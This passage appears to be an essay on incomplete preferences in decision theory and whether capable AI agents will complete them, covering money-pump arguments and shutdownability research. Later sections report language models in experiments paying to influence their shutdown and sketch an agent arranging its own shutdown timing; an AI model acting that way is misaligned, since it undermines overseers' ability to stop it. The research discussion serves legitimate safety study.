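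Here the completion adds new information, but that information comes from the assumption of stationarity. If the person makes an exception for today because they are hungry now and bananas fill them up, the assumption is false, and the conclusion about today may be false too.

An assumption like this can also conflict with the data. In another of Caradonna and Chambers's examples, someone chooses between endless daily sequences of fruit, and the assumption is that putting the same fruit in front of two sequences never changes their ranking. Let x and y be two sequences. The person prefers an apple followed by x to a banana followed by y, and a banana followed by x to an apple followed by y. Under the assumption, x must be better than y. But the person also prefers cherries followed by y to dragonfruit followed by x, and dragonfruit followed by y to cherries followed by x, so y must be better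 than x. The four observed preferences contain no cycle and can be completed in many ways, but no completion satisfies the assumption.

### When the choice of rule is informative

An assumption about structure is a better basis for completing an ordering than a coin toss because it can conflict with the agent's choices. An observer who suspects that an agent is stationary can offer it pairs of options at several delays and see whether its ranking changes. If stationarity holds for many pairs that weren't used in the completion, she has some reason to trust what it implies about a pair she hasn't tested.

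If engineers know that the software agent fills the gaps in its preferences alphabetically, they can predict its choices between audits and bug fixes very well by completing its ordering the same way. On the behavioural reading, the completed ordering is then a correct account of what the agent prefers. On the mental reading, the engineers have learned how the agent acts when it has no preference, and it still has none between audits and bug fixes. Renaming the audit "security audit" would make the agent choose the bug fix.

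## What changes when uncertain prospects and beliefs must be completed too?

A completed ranking of a finite list of outcomes only has to be transitive, so an observer can fill any single gap however she likes. She has less freedom once the list includes lotteries, because many rankings of lotteries don't fit any expected-utility calculation. If the agent is unsure what its actions will lead to, she may have to fill in some of its beliefs as well.

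Gaps in an agent's preferences also cause a problem for von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, which scores the bug fix by finding the odds at which the agent is indifferent between it and a lottery over the audit and the copy-editing. An agent with gaps may not be indifferent at any odds. For example, it might prefer the bug fix when the chance of the audit is below 0.5, prefer the lottery when that chance is above 0.7, and in between neither prefer one nor be indifferent. Its choices then show only that the bug fix's score lies somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7, so an observer who assigns it 0.6 is choosing that exact number herself.

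### One utility function or many?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded in 1944 that people may be unable to compare every pair of options. They suggested that utility would then become a "many-dimensional vector concept", but didn't develop the idea. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, took up the problem and looked for a single utility function with two properties:

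- If the agent prefers lottery p to lottery q, then p has the higher expected utility.
- If the agent is indifferent between p and q, they have the same expected utility.

These conditions hold in only one direction. The agent may not prefer p even if p has the higher expected utility, because the function also assigns numbers to lotteries that the agent hasn't ranked. An Aumann utility is therefore the utility function of one completion. The mathematics is more delicate than Szpilrajn's. Aumann (1964) reported in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom: A Correction* that one of the original theorems was false as stated and needed extra conditions.

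Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, published in 2004, use a set of utility functions instead of one. They assume that the agent's preferences are transitive and meet two further conditions:

- Independence: if p is at least as good as q, this remains true when we mix both with a third lottery in the same proportions.
- Continuity: if each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, the same holds for the lotteries that the two sequences approach.

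They prove that there is then a set U of utility functions such that

p ≽ q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U,

where E_p(u) is the expected utility of p according to u. This condition runs both ways. If some functions in U put p higher and others put q higher, the agent has a gap between p and q. The theorem covers any finite list of outcomes and many infinite ones.

The proof is geometric. A lottery over finitely many outcomes is a list of probabilities, so we can subtract one lottery, q, from another, p. Independence implies that whether p is at least as good as q depends only on this difference. The differences that the agent accepts form a cone, because adding two of them or scaling one up gives a direction that the agent also accepts. Continuity ensures that the cone contains its boundary. If p is not at least as good as q, their difference lies outside the cone, and a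 flat surface can always separate such a cone from a point outside it. That surface corresponds to a utility function that respects all the agent's preferences but ranks p below q. U is the set of all utility functions that respect the agent's preferences.

One can still extract a single Aumann utility from U. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Manolo 2002), a pseudonymous draft of the same paper, does so by listing functions from U, rescaling them, halving the weight at each step down the list, and adding them up. The halving only makes the sum finite. The result is a legitimate completion, but how it ranks options the agent left unranked depends partly on the order of the list. As Manolo notes, nobody can recover the agent's preferences from this completion.

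### Trading safety against speed

Suppose the software agent must release one of two patches. Patch X scores 10 for safety and 2 for speed, and patch Y scores 4 for safety and 9 for speed. The agent puts weight w on safety and 1 − w on speed, so X is worth 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w, and Y is worth 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w. The patches are worth the same when w is 7/13, or about 0.54, and X is worth more when w is higher.

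The agent's preferences may not determine the weight w exactly. Suppose the agent would give up two points of speed for three of safety, which requires w to be at least 0.4. It would also give up three points of safety for seven of speed, which requires w to be at most 0.7. If nothing else in its preferences bears on the trade-off, every weight in that range fits.

| Weight on safety | Patch X | Patch Y |
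|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| 0.55 | 6.4 | 6.25 |
| 0.7 | 7.6 | 5.5 |

X and Y form a gap, and it is wide because Y would need three more points of safety to be at least as good as X at every weight. An observer who wants a single utility function might set the weight at 0.55, the midpoint of the range. This keeps every preference the agent has, but it also adds a preference for X that the agent lacks.

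The midpoint is not a neutral choice, because it depends on how we describe the range. We could equally describe the agent by how many points of safety it would trade for one point of speed, which is between about 0.43 and 1.5. The midpoint of that range is about 0.96, which corresponds to a weight on safety of 0.51, and at that weight Y wins.

Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, suggest thinking of each utility function as one of the agent's rational "selves". An agent with a set U prefers one lottery to another only if none of its selves objects. But we can't count the selves from the agent's pairwise preferences. The difference between two patches' scores changes linearly with w, so if one patch scores higher at weights 0.4 and 0.7, it also scores higher at every weight in between. An agent with just those two selves therefore has the same preferences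 as an agent with a self for every weight from 0.4 to 0.7.

Choices from larger menus can distinguish the two agents. Add a patch Z that scores 7.5 for safety and 6 for speed. Y beats Z at a weight of 0.4 and X beats it at 0.7, but Z is the best of the three at 0.55. If each agent picks only what one of its selves ranks first, the agent with two selves would never release Z, but the agent with the whole range might. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane report the corresponding result for beliefs in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*: under this rule, choices from menus can distinguish any two sets of probabilities. A questionnaire that offered only pairs would miss this information.

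### Gaps in belief

Let A be the proposition that the company's login page has a security hole, and B the proposition that its payment page has one. The agent gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.5, and has no view on how likely it is that both pages have holes.

Those two numbers already limit the answer. Both pages can't have holes more often than the payment page alone does, so the probability of A and B is at most 0.5. And since 0.6 and 0.5 add up to 1.1, the two propositions must overlap by at least 0.1. In general:

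max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

An agent that goes outside these limits is vulnerable to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose it gives A and B a probability of 0.55. It should then be willing to pay 55 cents for a ticket worth $1 if both pages have holes, and to sell for 50 cents a ticket worth $1 if the payment page has one. These trades leave it 5 cents down, and it can't win that back. If both pages have holes, the two payouts cancel, and otherwise the ticket it bought pays nothing.

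Coherence doesn't favour any value within the limits. Bruno de Finetti proved that a partial assignment of probabilities is immune to Dutch books exactly when we can extend it to a probability function over every sentence of the language. Jeffrey calls this de Finetti's lemma in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*. Like Szpilrajn's theorem, it guarantees that a completion exists, and there are usually many.

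An observer might fill this gap with 0.3, which is both the midpoint of the range and the product of 0.6 and 0.5. But multiplying assumes that the two holes are independent, so that finding one in the login page would leave the probability of the other at 0.5. If she had filled in 0.5, the same discovery would raise that probability to 5/6, and if she had filled in 0.1, it would lower it to 1/6. Her choice of number therefore also decides how the agent would respond to evidence. A company that wants to know whether the agent will check the payment page after finding a hole in the login page can't get the answer from her completion unless she has evidence about how the agent thinks the two are connected.

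### When beliefs and values both have gaps

An option's expected utility depends on both probabilities and utilities. If the agent's preferences settle neither, each candidate completion is a pair of one probability function and one utility function. The agent weakly prefers an option when it has at least as much expected utility as the alternative under every pair in the set. *A representation of partially ordered preferences* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 1995) gives axioms under which such a set exists.

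It would be simpler to keep one set of beliefs and another of values, and to allow every combination of the two. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) observes that this arises naturally when people assess beliefs and values separately, but that no compelling axioms support it. It can also eliminate preferences. In an example from Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, an agent compares the middle of three outcomes with a gamble between the best and the worst.

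| | Probabilities (best, middle, worst) | Value of the middle outcome | Value of "best or worst" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Second pair | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| First pair's beliefs, second pair's values | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Both pairs favour the middle outcome, but the mixture reverses the verdict.

Averaging causes a different problem. Suppose the set contains two pairs, with utility measured on a scale where failure is 0 and a patch on time is 1. One pair gives a hole in the login page a probability of 0.2 and a late patch a utility of 0.2. The other gives 0.8 for both. If we average the expected utilities, a hole gets a probability of 0.5, and a late patch is worth 0.68 if there is a hole and 0.32 if there isn't, although in neither pair does its value depend on the hole. The average keeps every preference that the two pairs share,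 so it is a completion, but we can't split it into one set of beliefs and one set of values that don't depend on the facts.

Nau also finds that if we delete completeness from a standard set of axioms, the remaining axioms guarantee at least one pair of a probability and a utility that respects all the agent's preferences, as an Aumann utility does, but they don't guarantee that all such pairs together reproduce exactly those preferences. To guarantee this, Nau has to strengthen the axiom that keeps the ranking of outcomes independent of the facts.

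### Is it enough that some completion exists?

Many decision theorists accept that a rational agent's preferences and beliefs can have gaps, but still think they should be coherently extendable. They are coherently extendable if some complete set of preferences and beliefs includes all of them and satisfies the other conditions of rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the idea to Richard Jeffrey and describes it as the view of most decision theorists. The philosophers Mark Kaplan and James Joyce have defended versions of it. Kaplan objects to requiring more precision than the evidence supports, and Joyce argues that evidence can leave a rational agent without exact degrees of belief.

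Jeffrey compares the requirement to logical consistency. A set of sentences is consistent exactly when we can extend it to a consistent set of verdicts on every sentence in the language. Nobody could hold such a complete set of opinions, and a person with consistent beliefs isn't committed to any particular one. For example, someone who believes only that it will rain or snow tomorrow has consistent beliefs because there is a possible tomorrow on which it rains, but she doesn't therefore believe that it will rain.

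Jeffrey says explicitly that giving A and B definite probabilities doesn't commit anyone to a definite probability for both together. The same holds for the two patches. A weight of 0.55 shows that the agent's preferences are coherent, but so does 0.45, which favours Y. If passing the test committed the agent to every completion, it would be committed to contradictory preferences, and the test gives no basis for choosing just one.

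Preferences over lotteries must do more than avoid cycles to be consistent with expected utility. The Encyclopedia gives a version of the Allais paradox in which people choose between $2,400 for certain and one of a hundred tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many take the certain money. The same people often prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. These two preferences contain no cycle, so Szpilrajn's method can complete them. But if we set the utility of nothing at 0, the first preference requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to exceed 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second requires the reverse.

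Some philosophers think that these preferences are rational and that expected utility theory is wrong to exclude them. Lara Buchak, for example, has developed a theory that lets people give extra weight to the risk of a bad result. This is an objection to one way of applying the test, because a defender can replace the axioms with better ones and still ask whether some complete set of attitudes satisfies them. The result then depends on which axioms we accept, so an observer who reports that an agent's preferences are coherently extendable should say which axioms the extension satisfies.

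### Hidden ordering or no ordering?

Isaac Levi questions what the completions represent. On what he calls the black box reading, the agent has one exact set of probabilities, and each completion is a guess about it. On the permissibility reading, which he favours, the agent has no exact set and may use any of the completions to evaluate its options. Levi thinks that even a superhuman reasoner should sometimes lack exact probabilities, because an exact number would be arbitrary given the evidence. He suspects that Jeffrey's incomplete rankings are partial information about a complete one, though he reports that Jeffrey denied this in correspondence.

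Levi illustrates the difference with a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions, and one ball is drawn. Someone chooses between $100 if the ball is red and $100 if it is black, and picks red. She then chooses between $100 if it is red or yellow and $100 if it is black or yellow, and picks black or yellow. If each pick expresses a preference, the first implies that she thinks red is more likely than black and the second implies the opposite, so no probability function fits both.

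On the permissibility reading, she may give black any probability from 0 to 2/3. Each of her picks is best under some of these probabilities, so neither expresses a firm preference. She can therefore choose the bets whose odds she knows, and her attitudes still pass the test of coherent extendability. So the same two choices can pass or fail, depending on whether the observer recorded them as preferences or as picks between options she hadn't ranked.

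This affects how AI systems learn from people, because developers often train a language model by showing people two answers and making them choose the better one. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person who has to choose between answers she can't compare will look irrational to a system that assumes she has complete preferences, since she may choose differently the next time. They conclude that such systems should not assume complete preferences. An observer who makes this assumption about an AI agent could likewise mistake its incomplete preferences for irrationality.

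Levi's complaint counts against treating a successful test as evidence of a hidden ordering, but I don't think it counts against the test itself. Whether a complete, coherent set of attitudes exists is a mathematical question, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the agent has a hidden one.

### Must the agent accept what all completions share?

Even if the agent isn't committed to any one completion, it might be committed to whatever all the completions have in common. This seems right for belief. An agent that gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.5 should agree that the probability of A and B both being true is at least 0.1, even if it has never considered the question.

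Dushnik and Miller showed that completions share nothing beyond the original ordering when they only have to be transitive. Completions of preferences over lotteries can share more when they must also fit expected utility theory. We can adapt an example about apples and oranges from Lederman's (2023) *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* to the patches. Suppose the agent tosses a coin to decide how to change its current patch. Heads adds five points of safety and removes four of speed, while tails removes four points of safety and adds five of speed. With weights between 0.4 and 0.7, the agent has a gap between the current patch and each of the two results. But on average the toss adds half a point of safety and half a point of speed, so it is better than the current patch at every weight.

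Lederman finds it very plausible that nobody should prefer a lottery unless they prefer at least one of its possible outcomes to some outcome of the alternative. He calls this principle Negative Dominance. The agent will end up with one of the two changed patches, and it prefers neither to what it has now. Lederman proves that Negative Dominance conflicts with independence when preferences have enough gaps of this kind, and he builds a consistent theory that gives up independence instead.

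An agent that declines to prefer the coin toss still passes the test of coherent extendability, because a completion only has to keep the preferences the agent already has. This is so even though the agent arguably has a good reason to toss the coin, since it expects to gain at every weight it takes seriously. An observer who adds the missing preference because every completion contains it is relying on independence, much as the observer in the fruit example relied on stationarity. She can check this assumption by offering the agent the toss. If it keeps turning the toss down, even when she makes both results slightly better, she has evidence that her completions misrepresent how the agent evaluates gambles.

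## Will a capable agent complete its own preferences?

An observer who completes an agent's preference ordering has to supply comparisons that the agent never made. A well-known argument in AI safety implies that any sufficiently capable agent will fill these gaps itself. If the argument works, only weaker systems have gaps, and an advanced agent has made all the comparisons in its complete ordering itself.

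### The exploitation argument

Suppose the software agent is about to do an audit with a written report (A). It prefers this to an audit without a report (A-), and it has a gap between each of these audits and a bug fix (B). Someone offers it B in exchange for A. The agent doesn't prefer A to B, so it may accept. The same person then offers it A- in exchange for B. The agent doesn't prefer B to A-, so it may accept again. If it accepts both offers, it ends up with A-, although it could have kept A.

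An agent indifferent between A and B would refuse the second swap, because it would prefer B to A-. So the gap makes the loss possible. Decision theorists call such a series of trades a money pump. They call a strategy dominated if another available strategy is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

The argument for complete preferences has two premises:

1. Unless an agent behaves like an expected-utility maximiser, it is liable to follow dominated strategies.
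2. Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not follow dominated strategies.

It follows that advanced agents will behave like expected-utility maximisers, which have no gaps in their preferences. People who make this argument often add that such agents will probably seek resources and resist shutdown, which is why AI safety researchers care whether gaps can last.

### Is there a theorem behind the first premise?

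Writers on AI safety have often presented the first premise as a theorem. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) found that none of the theorems they cite implies it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent maximises expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms, but completeness is one of those axioms, and their theorem is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies but applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

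The remaining argument, the money pump, has its own assumptions. The agent's preferences allow it to make both swaps but don't compel it to. Thornley suggests that the agent can avoid the loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has given up A will refuse A-. It doesn't prefer A- to B, so it loses nothing by refusing.

An agent that looks ahead can follow this policy without ever acting against its preferences. Suppose an agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The policy rules out Y because Y is worse than X. This is a problem only if Z is worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z is also worse than X, so both options are worse than X, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept X.

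The proof assumes the agent knows which trades are coming and can predict its own later choices. An agent without that foresight may well lose out, but the cause could be its ignorance rather than the gaps in its preferences.

Thornley adds that the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 money pumps for the other three axioms all assume completeness. If the argument for completeness fails, those arguments don't apply to agents with gaps either.

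An agent that follows this policy is harder to interpret because its choices depend on its history. It refuses to swap B for A- if it once gave up A, but it might accept the same swap if it started with B. An observer who recorded only the final choice between B and A- would see the agent sometimes take A- and sometimes keep B, and might mistake a consistent policy for noise.

### A contract between subagents

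Mandler's scooter owner followed a simpler rule and kept what she had unless she preferred the alternative. This rule also protects the software agent from ending up with A-. But suppose the second swap leads to an improved audit (A+) instead. The agent refuses to swap A for B, so it never gets the chance to swap B for A+, which it prefers to A.

John Wentworth and David Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that missed gains of this kind give an agent a reason to fill its gaps. They model the agent as a committee of subagents. Each has a complete utility function and can veto any trade, so the whole agent prefers one option to another only when every subagent does. The following numbers adapt their example, in which two subagents share pizzas:

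| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 1 |

J and D both prefer pepperoni pizza to mushroom. But J vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and D vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. So if they have a mushroom pizza, they can get a pepperoni one only if someone offers that swap directly.

So they sign a contract. J gives up its veto on swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and D gives up its veto on swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. A swap from mushroom to anchovy costs J 1 and gains D 2, while a swap from anchovy to pepperoni gains J 3 and costs D 1. If they have plenty of mushroom and anchovy pizzas in stock, whether the contract pays depends on the offers they expect:

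| Mushroom-to-anchovy offers | Anchovy-to-pepperoni offers | Change for J | Change for D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +2 | +1 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | +7 |
| 1 | 4 | +11 | −2 |

At equal rates both gain, and they now have a complete ordering, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last. Neither J nor D had this ordering before. J refuses to sign at four to one because it would lose, and D refuses at one to four.

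Wentworth and Lorell get around such refusals with a lottery. In the four-to-one case, D gives up its veto for certain, and J gives up its own with a probability of one quarter, settled by a single random draw when they sign. On average, one swap of each kind then goes through, and both expect to gain as much as they would at equal rates. There is a three-in-four chance that J keeps its veto, in which case the pair treat mushroom and anchovy as if they were tied below pepperoni. If they had expected one-to-four offers, J would give up its veto for certain and D would usually keep its own, so the pair would usually treat anchovy and pepperoni as if tied above mushroom.

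J and D have the same utilities in both cases, but the resulting orderings are likely to differ. So an observer who meets the agent after the contract and sees it swap mushroom for anchovy can't tell how much either subagent likes anchovy. She would also need to know which offers the subagents had expected and how the draw came out.

Wentworth and Lorell think the same trick works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third option and either of them. They conclude that only agents without this pattern are stable, and that such agents behave like utility maximisers. They present this as an intuitive sketch and point out weaknesses. J and D look only one swap ahead when they trade, yet they consider the whole future when they sign the contract. That is odd for a single agent, though it makes sense if a designer or a training process sets the agent's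 preferences in advance. The argument also requires J and D to expect the same offers. If J expects four to one and D expects one to four, they may not find a contract they both want, although they might be able to bet on their disagreement instead.

### Planning ahead without filling the gaps

Sami Petersen objects that the contract helps J and D only because they trade badly without it. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proves that an agent can have gaps in its preferences and still never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain.

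The proof uses a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. Under this rule, the agent looks ahead at all available plans and sets aside any that its preferences rule out. It also avoids any plan that was worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier point. It may pick any of the rest. If the software agent can swap A for B and then B for A-, it either keeps A or stops at B. If the second swap leads to A+ instead, it ends up with A+ or B, but never A. It doesn't need to form a preference between audits and bug fixes in either case.

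The result also covers agents that are uncertain about what will happen. It requires Suzumura consistency, the condition under which a record of comparisons has a completion, but not transitivity.

Even if an agent never fills its gaps deliberately, they might close in practice as its choices accumulate, because each choice restricts what it can do later. Petersen calls this trammelling. Suppose the software agent picks the bug fix over the audit with a report, and then unexpectedly gets the chance to swap the bug fix for an audit without a report. It has a gap between the bug fix and the audit without a report, but it will always refuse the swap because it has already turned down a better audit. To an observer, this looks like a preference for the bug fix.

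Petersen argues that trammelling doesn't occur when the agent knows which choices it will face, or has probabilities for them. When unexpected options can arise, trammelling is limited. Suppose the options fall into separate groups, such as audits and bug fixes, and the agent can compare any two options in the same group but none in different groups. Then the agent never has to favour the best audit over the best bug fix, or the reverse, however many choices it makes.

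This limit depends on the strong assumption that the options fall into separate groups. They no longer do if the agent ranks even one outcome, such as deleting the company's data, below every audit and every bug fix. A weaker result still holds in that case. The agent can choose freely between options it can't compare, as long as it prefers no other option to any of them.

### Does the agent just pick a completion at the start?

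In a comment on the post, Wentworth objects that Petersen's agent does all its trammelling at once. It picks a plan before it acts, and from then on it behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Wentworth thinks the objection holds even though nobody could have predicted which plan the agent would pick.

Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it prefers hay. If we put it back at the start, it might walk towards the water.

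A complete ordering may also fit an agent's choices from one menu but not from the next. If the agent takes either A+ or B when it chooses from A, A+ and B, we could record a tie between A+ and B. That tie implies that the agent prefers an improved version of B to A+, but it may still take A+ when the next menu includes the improved version.

For a single run, though, Wentworth has a point, as the pizza example shows. Suppose that J and D expect equal numbers of the two offers and can randomise. We can plot every policy on a graph, with J's expected gain on one axis and D's on the other. Randomising between two policies gives another policy whose expected gains are an average of theirs, so the points form a region without dents. Any policy that no other policy beats lies on the region's outer edge, and we can draw a straight line through its point that leaves the whole region on one side.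 The slope of the line gives weights for J and D, and the policy maximises the weighted sum of their utilities.

Vetoing both swaps is not on the edge, because accepting both is better for J and for D. Accepting only the anchovy-to-pepperoni swap is on the edge, and so is accepting only the mushroom-to-anchovy swap. The agent might pick either of these or accept both swaps. Whichever it picks, its behaviour in that environment will fit a utility function, but on another run it might pick a policy that fits a different one. Wentworth is therefore right that a single run will fit a utility function, and Petersen is right that the agent's preferences don't determine which one.

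### How strong is the pressure to avoid exploitation?

The second premise of the exploitation argument is that advanced agents won't follow dominated strategies. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, accepts that training and competition will push AI systems away from such strategies but doubts that the systems will avoid them entirely.

Company boards face strong commercial pressure to decide well, yet many vote by majority, which can produce cyclic preferences. Two of three members may prefer X to Y, a different two may prefer Y to Z, and another two may prefer Z to X. Since boards keep voting this way, the risk that someone will exploit these cycles is presumably small, or the benefits of majority voting outweigh it.

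An exploiter would have to know about the weakness, want to use it and be able to offer the right trades. Someone with those advantages could often do just as well by lying to the agent or by knowing more about the stock market, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect the agent against either. Satisfying them also takes effort that developers could have spent on making the agent better at something else, and Bales notes that calculating expected utilities over a detailed picture of the world quickly becomes too much for any computer.

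Bales mentions a further problem for an AI system that builds its own successor. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences would have to lack one of these, and it might pay for a swap that its maker considers a change for the worse. This problem mostly disappears if the maker has a gap in its preferences instead of a cycle. A successor that prefers audits to bug fixes might pay a dollar to do an audit instead of a fix, but its maker, which can't compare the two, would probably not mind. So an agent may have little reason either to fill its gaps or to protect them.

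Bales and Thornley disagree about completeness, partly because they ask different questions. Thornley asks whether an AI agent will really decide by maximising expected utility. Bales asks only whether we can model its behaviour that way, and suspects that for this purpose the money pump for completeness does succeed. Even so, Bales finds no money pump for continuity, the axiom that rules out paying a fixed price to avoid an arbitrarily small risk. (Bales also points out that a model of this kind is useful only if we restrict the utility functions, since any behaviour maximises some utility function.)

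Bales still concludes that AI systems will come closer to maximising expected utility than they otherwise would, especially in situations they meet often or where exploitation is a serious risk. This suggests that an agent will tend to act on a complete ordering where it trades often and others could profit from gaps in its preferences. Gaps could last much longer between options that nobody offers it in sequence. An observer who found complete preferences in the first kind of case would then have little reason to expect them in the second.

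### Training agents to keep their gaps

Some researchers want agents to have a permanent gap in their preferences. They train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens from the start of a run until shutdown. Such an agent prefers doing more work to less before a given shutdown time, but it has no preference between early and late shutdown. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley et al., 2025) argues that the agent would plausibly not spend resources on changing when it is shut down, and so wouldn't resist shutdown.

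Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents of this kind to collect coins in small grid worlds. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to more complex agents and to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. During training, an agent gets less reward if it keeps choosing trajectories of the same length. The researchers measure how evenly it spreads its choices with a score for neutrality:

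Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) log₂ Pr(L = l)

Here Pr(L = l) is the probability that the run has length l. With two possible lengths, the score is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. A second score, usefulness, compares the coins the agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of that length.

The language models reached nearly the maximum usefulness. Cullen and colleagues then tested them on a new kind of task, in which they could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. Training roughly halved the average probability that they would do so. Qwen's fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Before training, this was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts for both models. Afterwards, that fell to 1 per cent of prompts for Qwen and practically none for Llama. So the training carried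 over to a situation it hadn't covered, though both models still tried to influence shutdown fairly often.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) thinks this gap makes agents perform much worse. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or press a button that extends the run and collect a hundred. A perfectly neutral agent presses the button half the time and averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent always presses it and gets 100. Yet the neutral agent's usefulness score is perfect, because it collects as many coins as possible in whichever run it gets. Thorstad compares it to a man who reasons that, whether or not he ends up in jail for tax evasion, he will have more money if he doesn't pay his taxes. The man overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the neutral agent ignores how its actions affect the length of the run.

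By the small-improvement test, the same loss is evidence that the agent really has a gap, since it goes on choosing at random even though the longer run offers extra coins. (On the mental reading of preference there is another possibility, which is that training has simply taught it to randomise.)

A gap may not be enough to stop an agent from interfering with its own shutdown. In the discussion of Petersen's post, Wentworth worries that an agent might arrange to be shut down in some circumstances and to keep running in others. Suppose an agent is shut down early in half of its runs, and one run in five is going badly. If shutdown is unrelated to how the run is going, 40 per cent of runs finish well, 10 per cent finish badly and 50 per cent end early. If the agent instead shuts itself down in every bad run and in three-eighths of the good ones, 50 per cent finish well, none finish badly and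 50 per cent still end early. The agent prefers good full-length runs to bad ones, so it has gained by controlling when it is shut down, without changing the overall chance of early shutdown. Petersen replies that the full proposal for such agents includes further requirements meant to prevent this, but had not yet worked out exactly how they would combine with Dynamic Strong Maximality.

None of these experiments tests the contract argument directly, because the researchers trained the gap into the agents and gave them no chance to rewrite their own preferences. A direct test would give a capable agent that chance, in an environment where filling the gap benefits the agent, and check whether the gap remained.

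### Who completed the ordering?

Suppose an observer has a complete ordering that fits everything an agent has done, and it ranks pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last. What this ordering reveals about the agent's values depends on how the ordering came about.

The agent may have adopted the ordering as its own, as J and D do when they sign the contract. The ordering then guides its choices, so the observer can use it to predict what the agent will do in new situations while the contract holds. But she shouldn't conclude that every part of the agent likes anchovy more than mushroom. J accepts anchovy only to get pepperoni more often, and would start vetoing anchovy again if the contract lapsed. If the agent had instead rewritten J's utilities to match the new ordering, J would no longer dislike anchovy.

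The agent's behaviour may merely fit the ordering, as the mule's behaviour fits a preference for hay. In that case, the observer has learned which plan the agent is following, so she can predict the rest of the run, but not what the agent would do if it started again. She has also learned that the agent's preferences allowed this plan, which rules out some hypotheses about what it values but doesn't show that it values anchovy more than mushroom.

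The observer may instead have supplied the missing comparisons herself. If the agent refuses to swap mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for mushroom, and she ranks anchovy higher because her scoring method does, then that part of the ordering reflects her method. It might still predict the agent's choices, but she would have to test this separately.

With an AI agent, she can often tell these cases apart by running many copies from the same starting point and offering each a single choice between mushroom and anchovy, with no trades to follow. Copies made after the agent has adopted the ordering should all take anchovy. If the agent was only following a plan, copies made before it chose the plan may split between the two. She has to know when the agent settled on its ordering, because copies of J and D made before the random draw could adopt different orderings and so also split.

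## Does being describable by a utility function mean having that utility function?

When an AI agent has made every comparison in its preference ordering, and the ordering covers lotteries as well as outcomes, observers usually describe the agent with a utility function. Many then treat this function as something the agent has. A representation theorem can prove that the description fits. Philosophers disagree about what else must be true for the agent to have those utilities, and some think nothing else is required.

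### What the theorems prove

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns lotteries with known probabilities. If an agent's preferences satisfy their four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. This function is unique apart from its zero point and unit. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) points out that one number per outcome is therefore enough to encode preferences over uncountably many lotteries.

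Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 doesn't assume known probabilities. Its options are acts, which assign a consequence to each possible state of the world. Releasing a patch, for example, leads to a working login page if the patch is sound and to an outage if it isn't. If an agent's preferences between acts satisfy Savage's axioms, there is exactly one probability function p, and one utility function u apart from zero point and unit, such that the agent ranks every act by

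Σ p(s) × u(consequence of the act in state s),

where the sum runs over all states s.

The belief and utility functions that a representation theorem gives are unique only among descriptions of the same form. Elliott (2017), in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, stresses that every such theorem assumes a rule for combining beliefs with utilities, and usually also restricts what the two functions can look like. Changing the rule would change which functions fit the same preferences.

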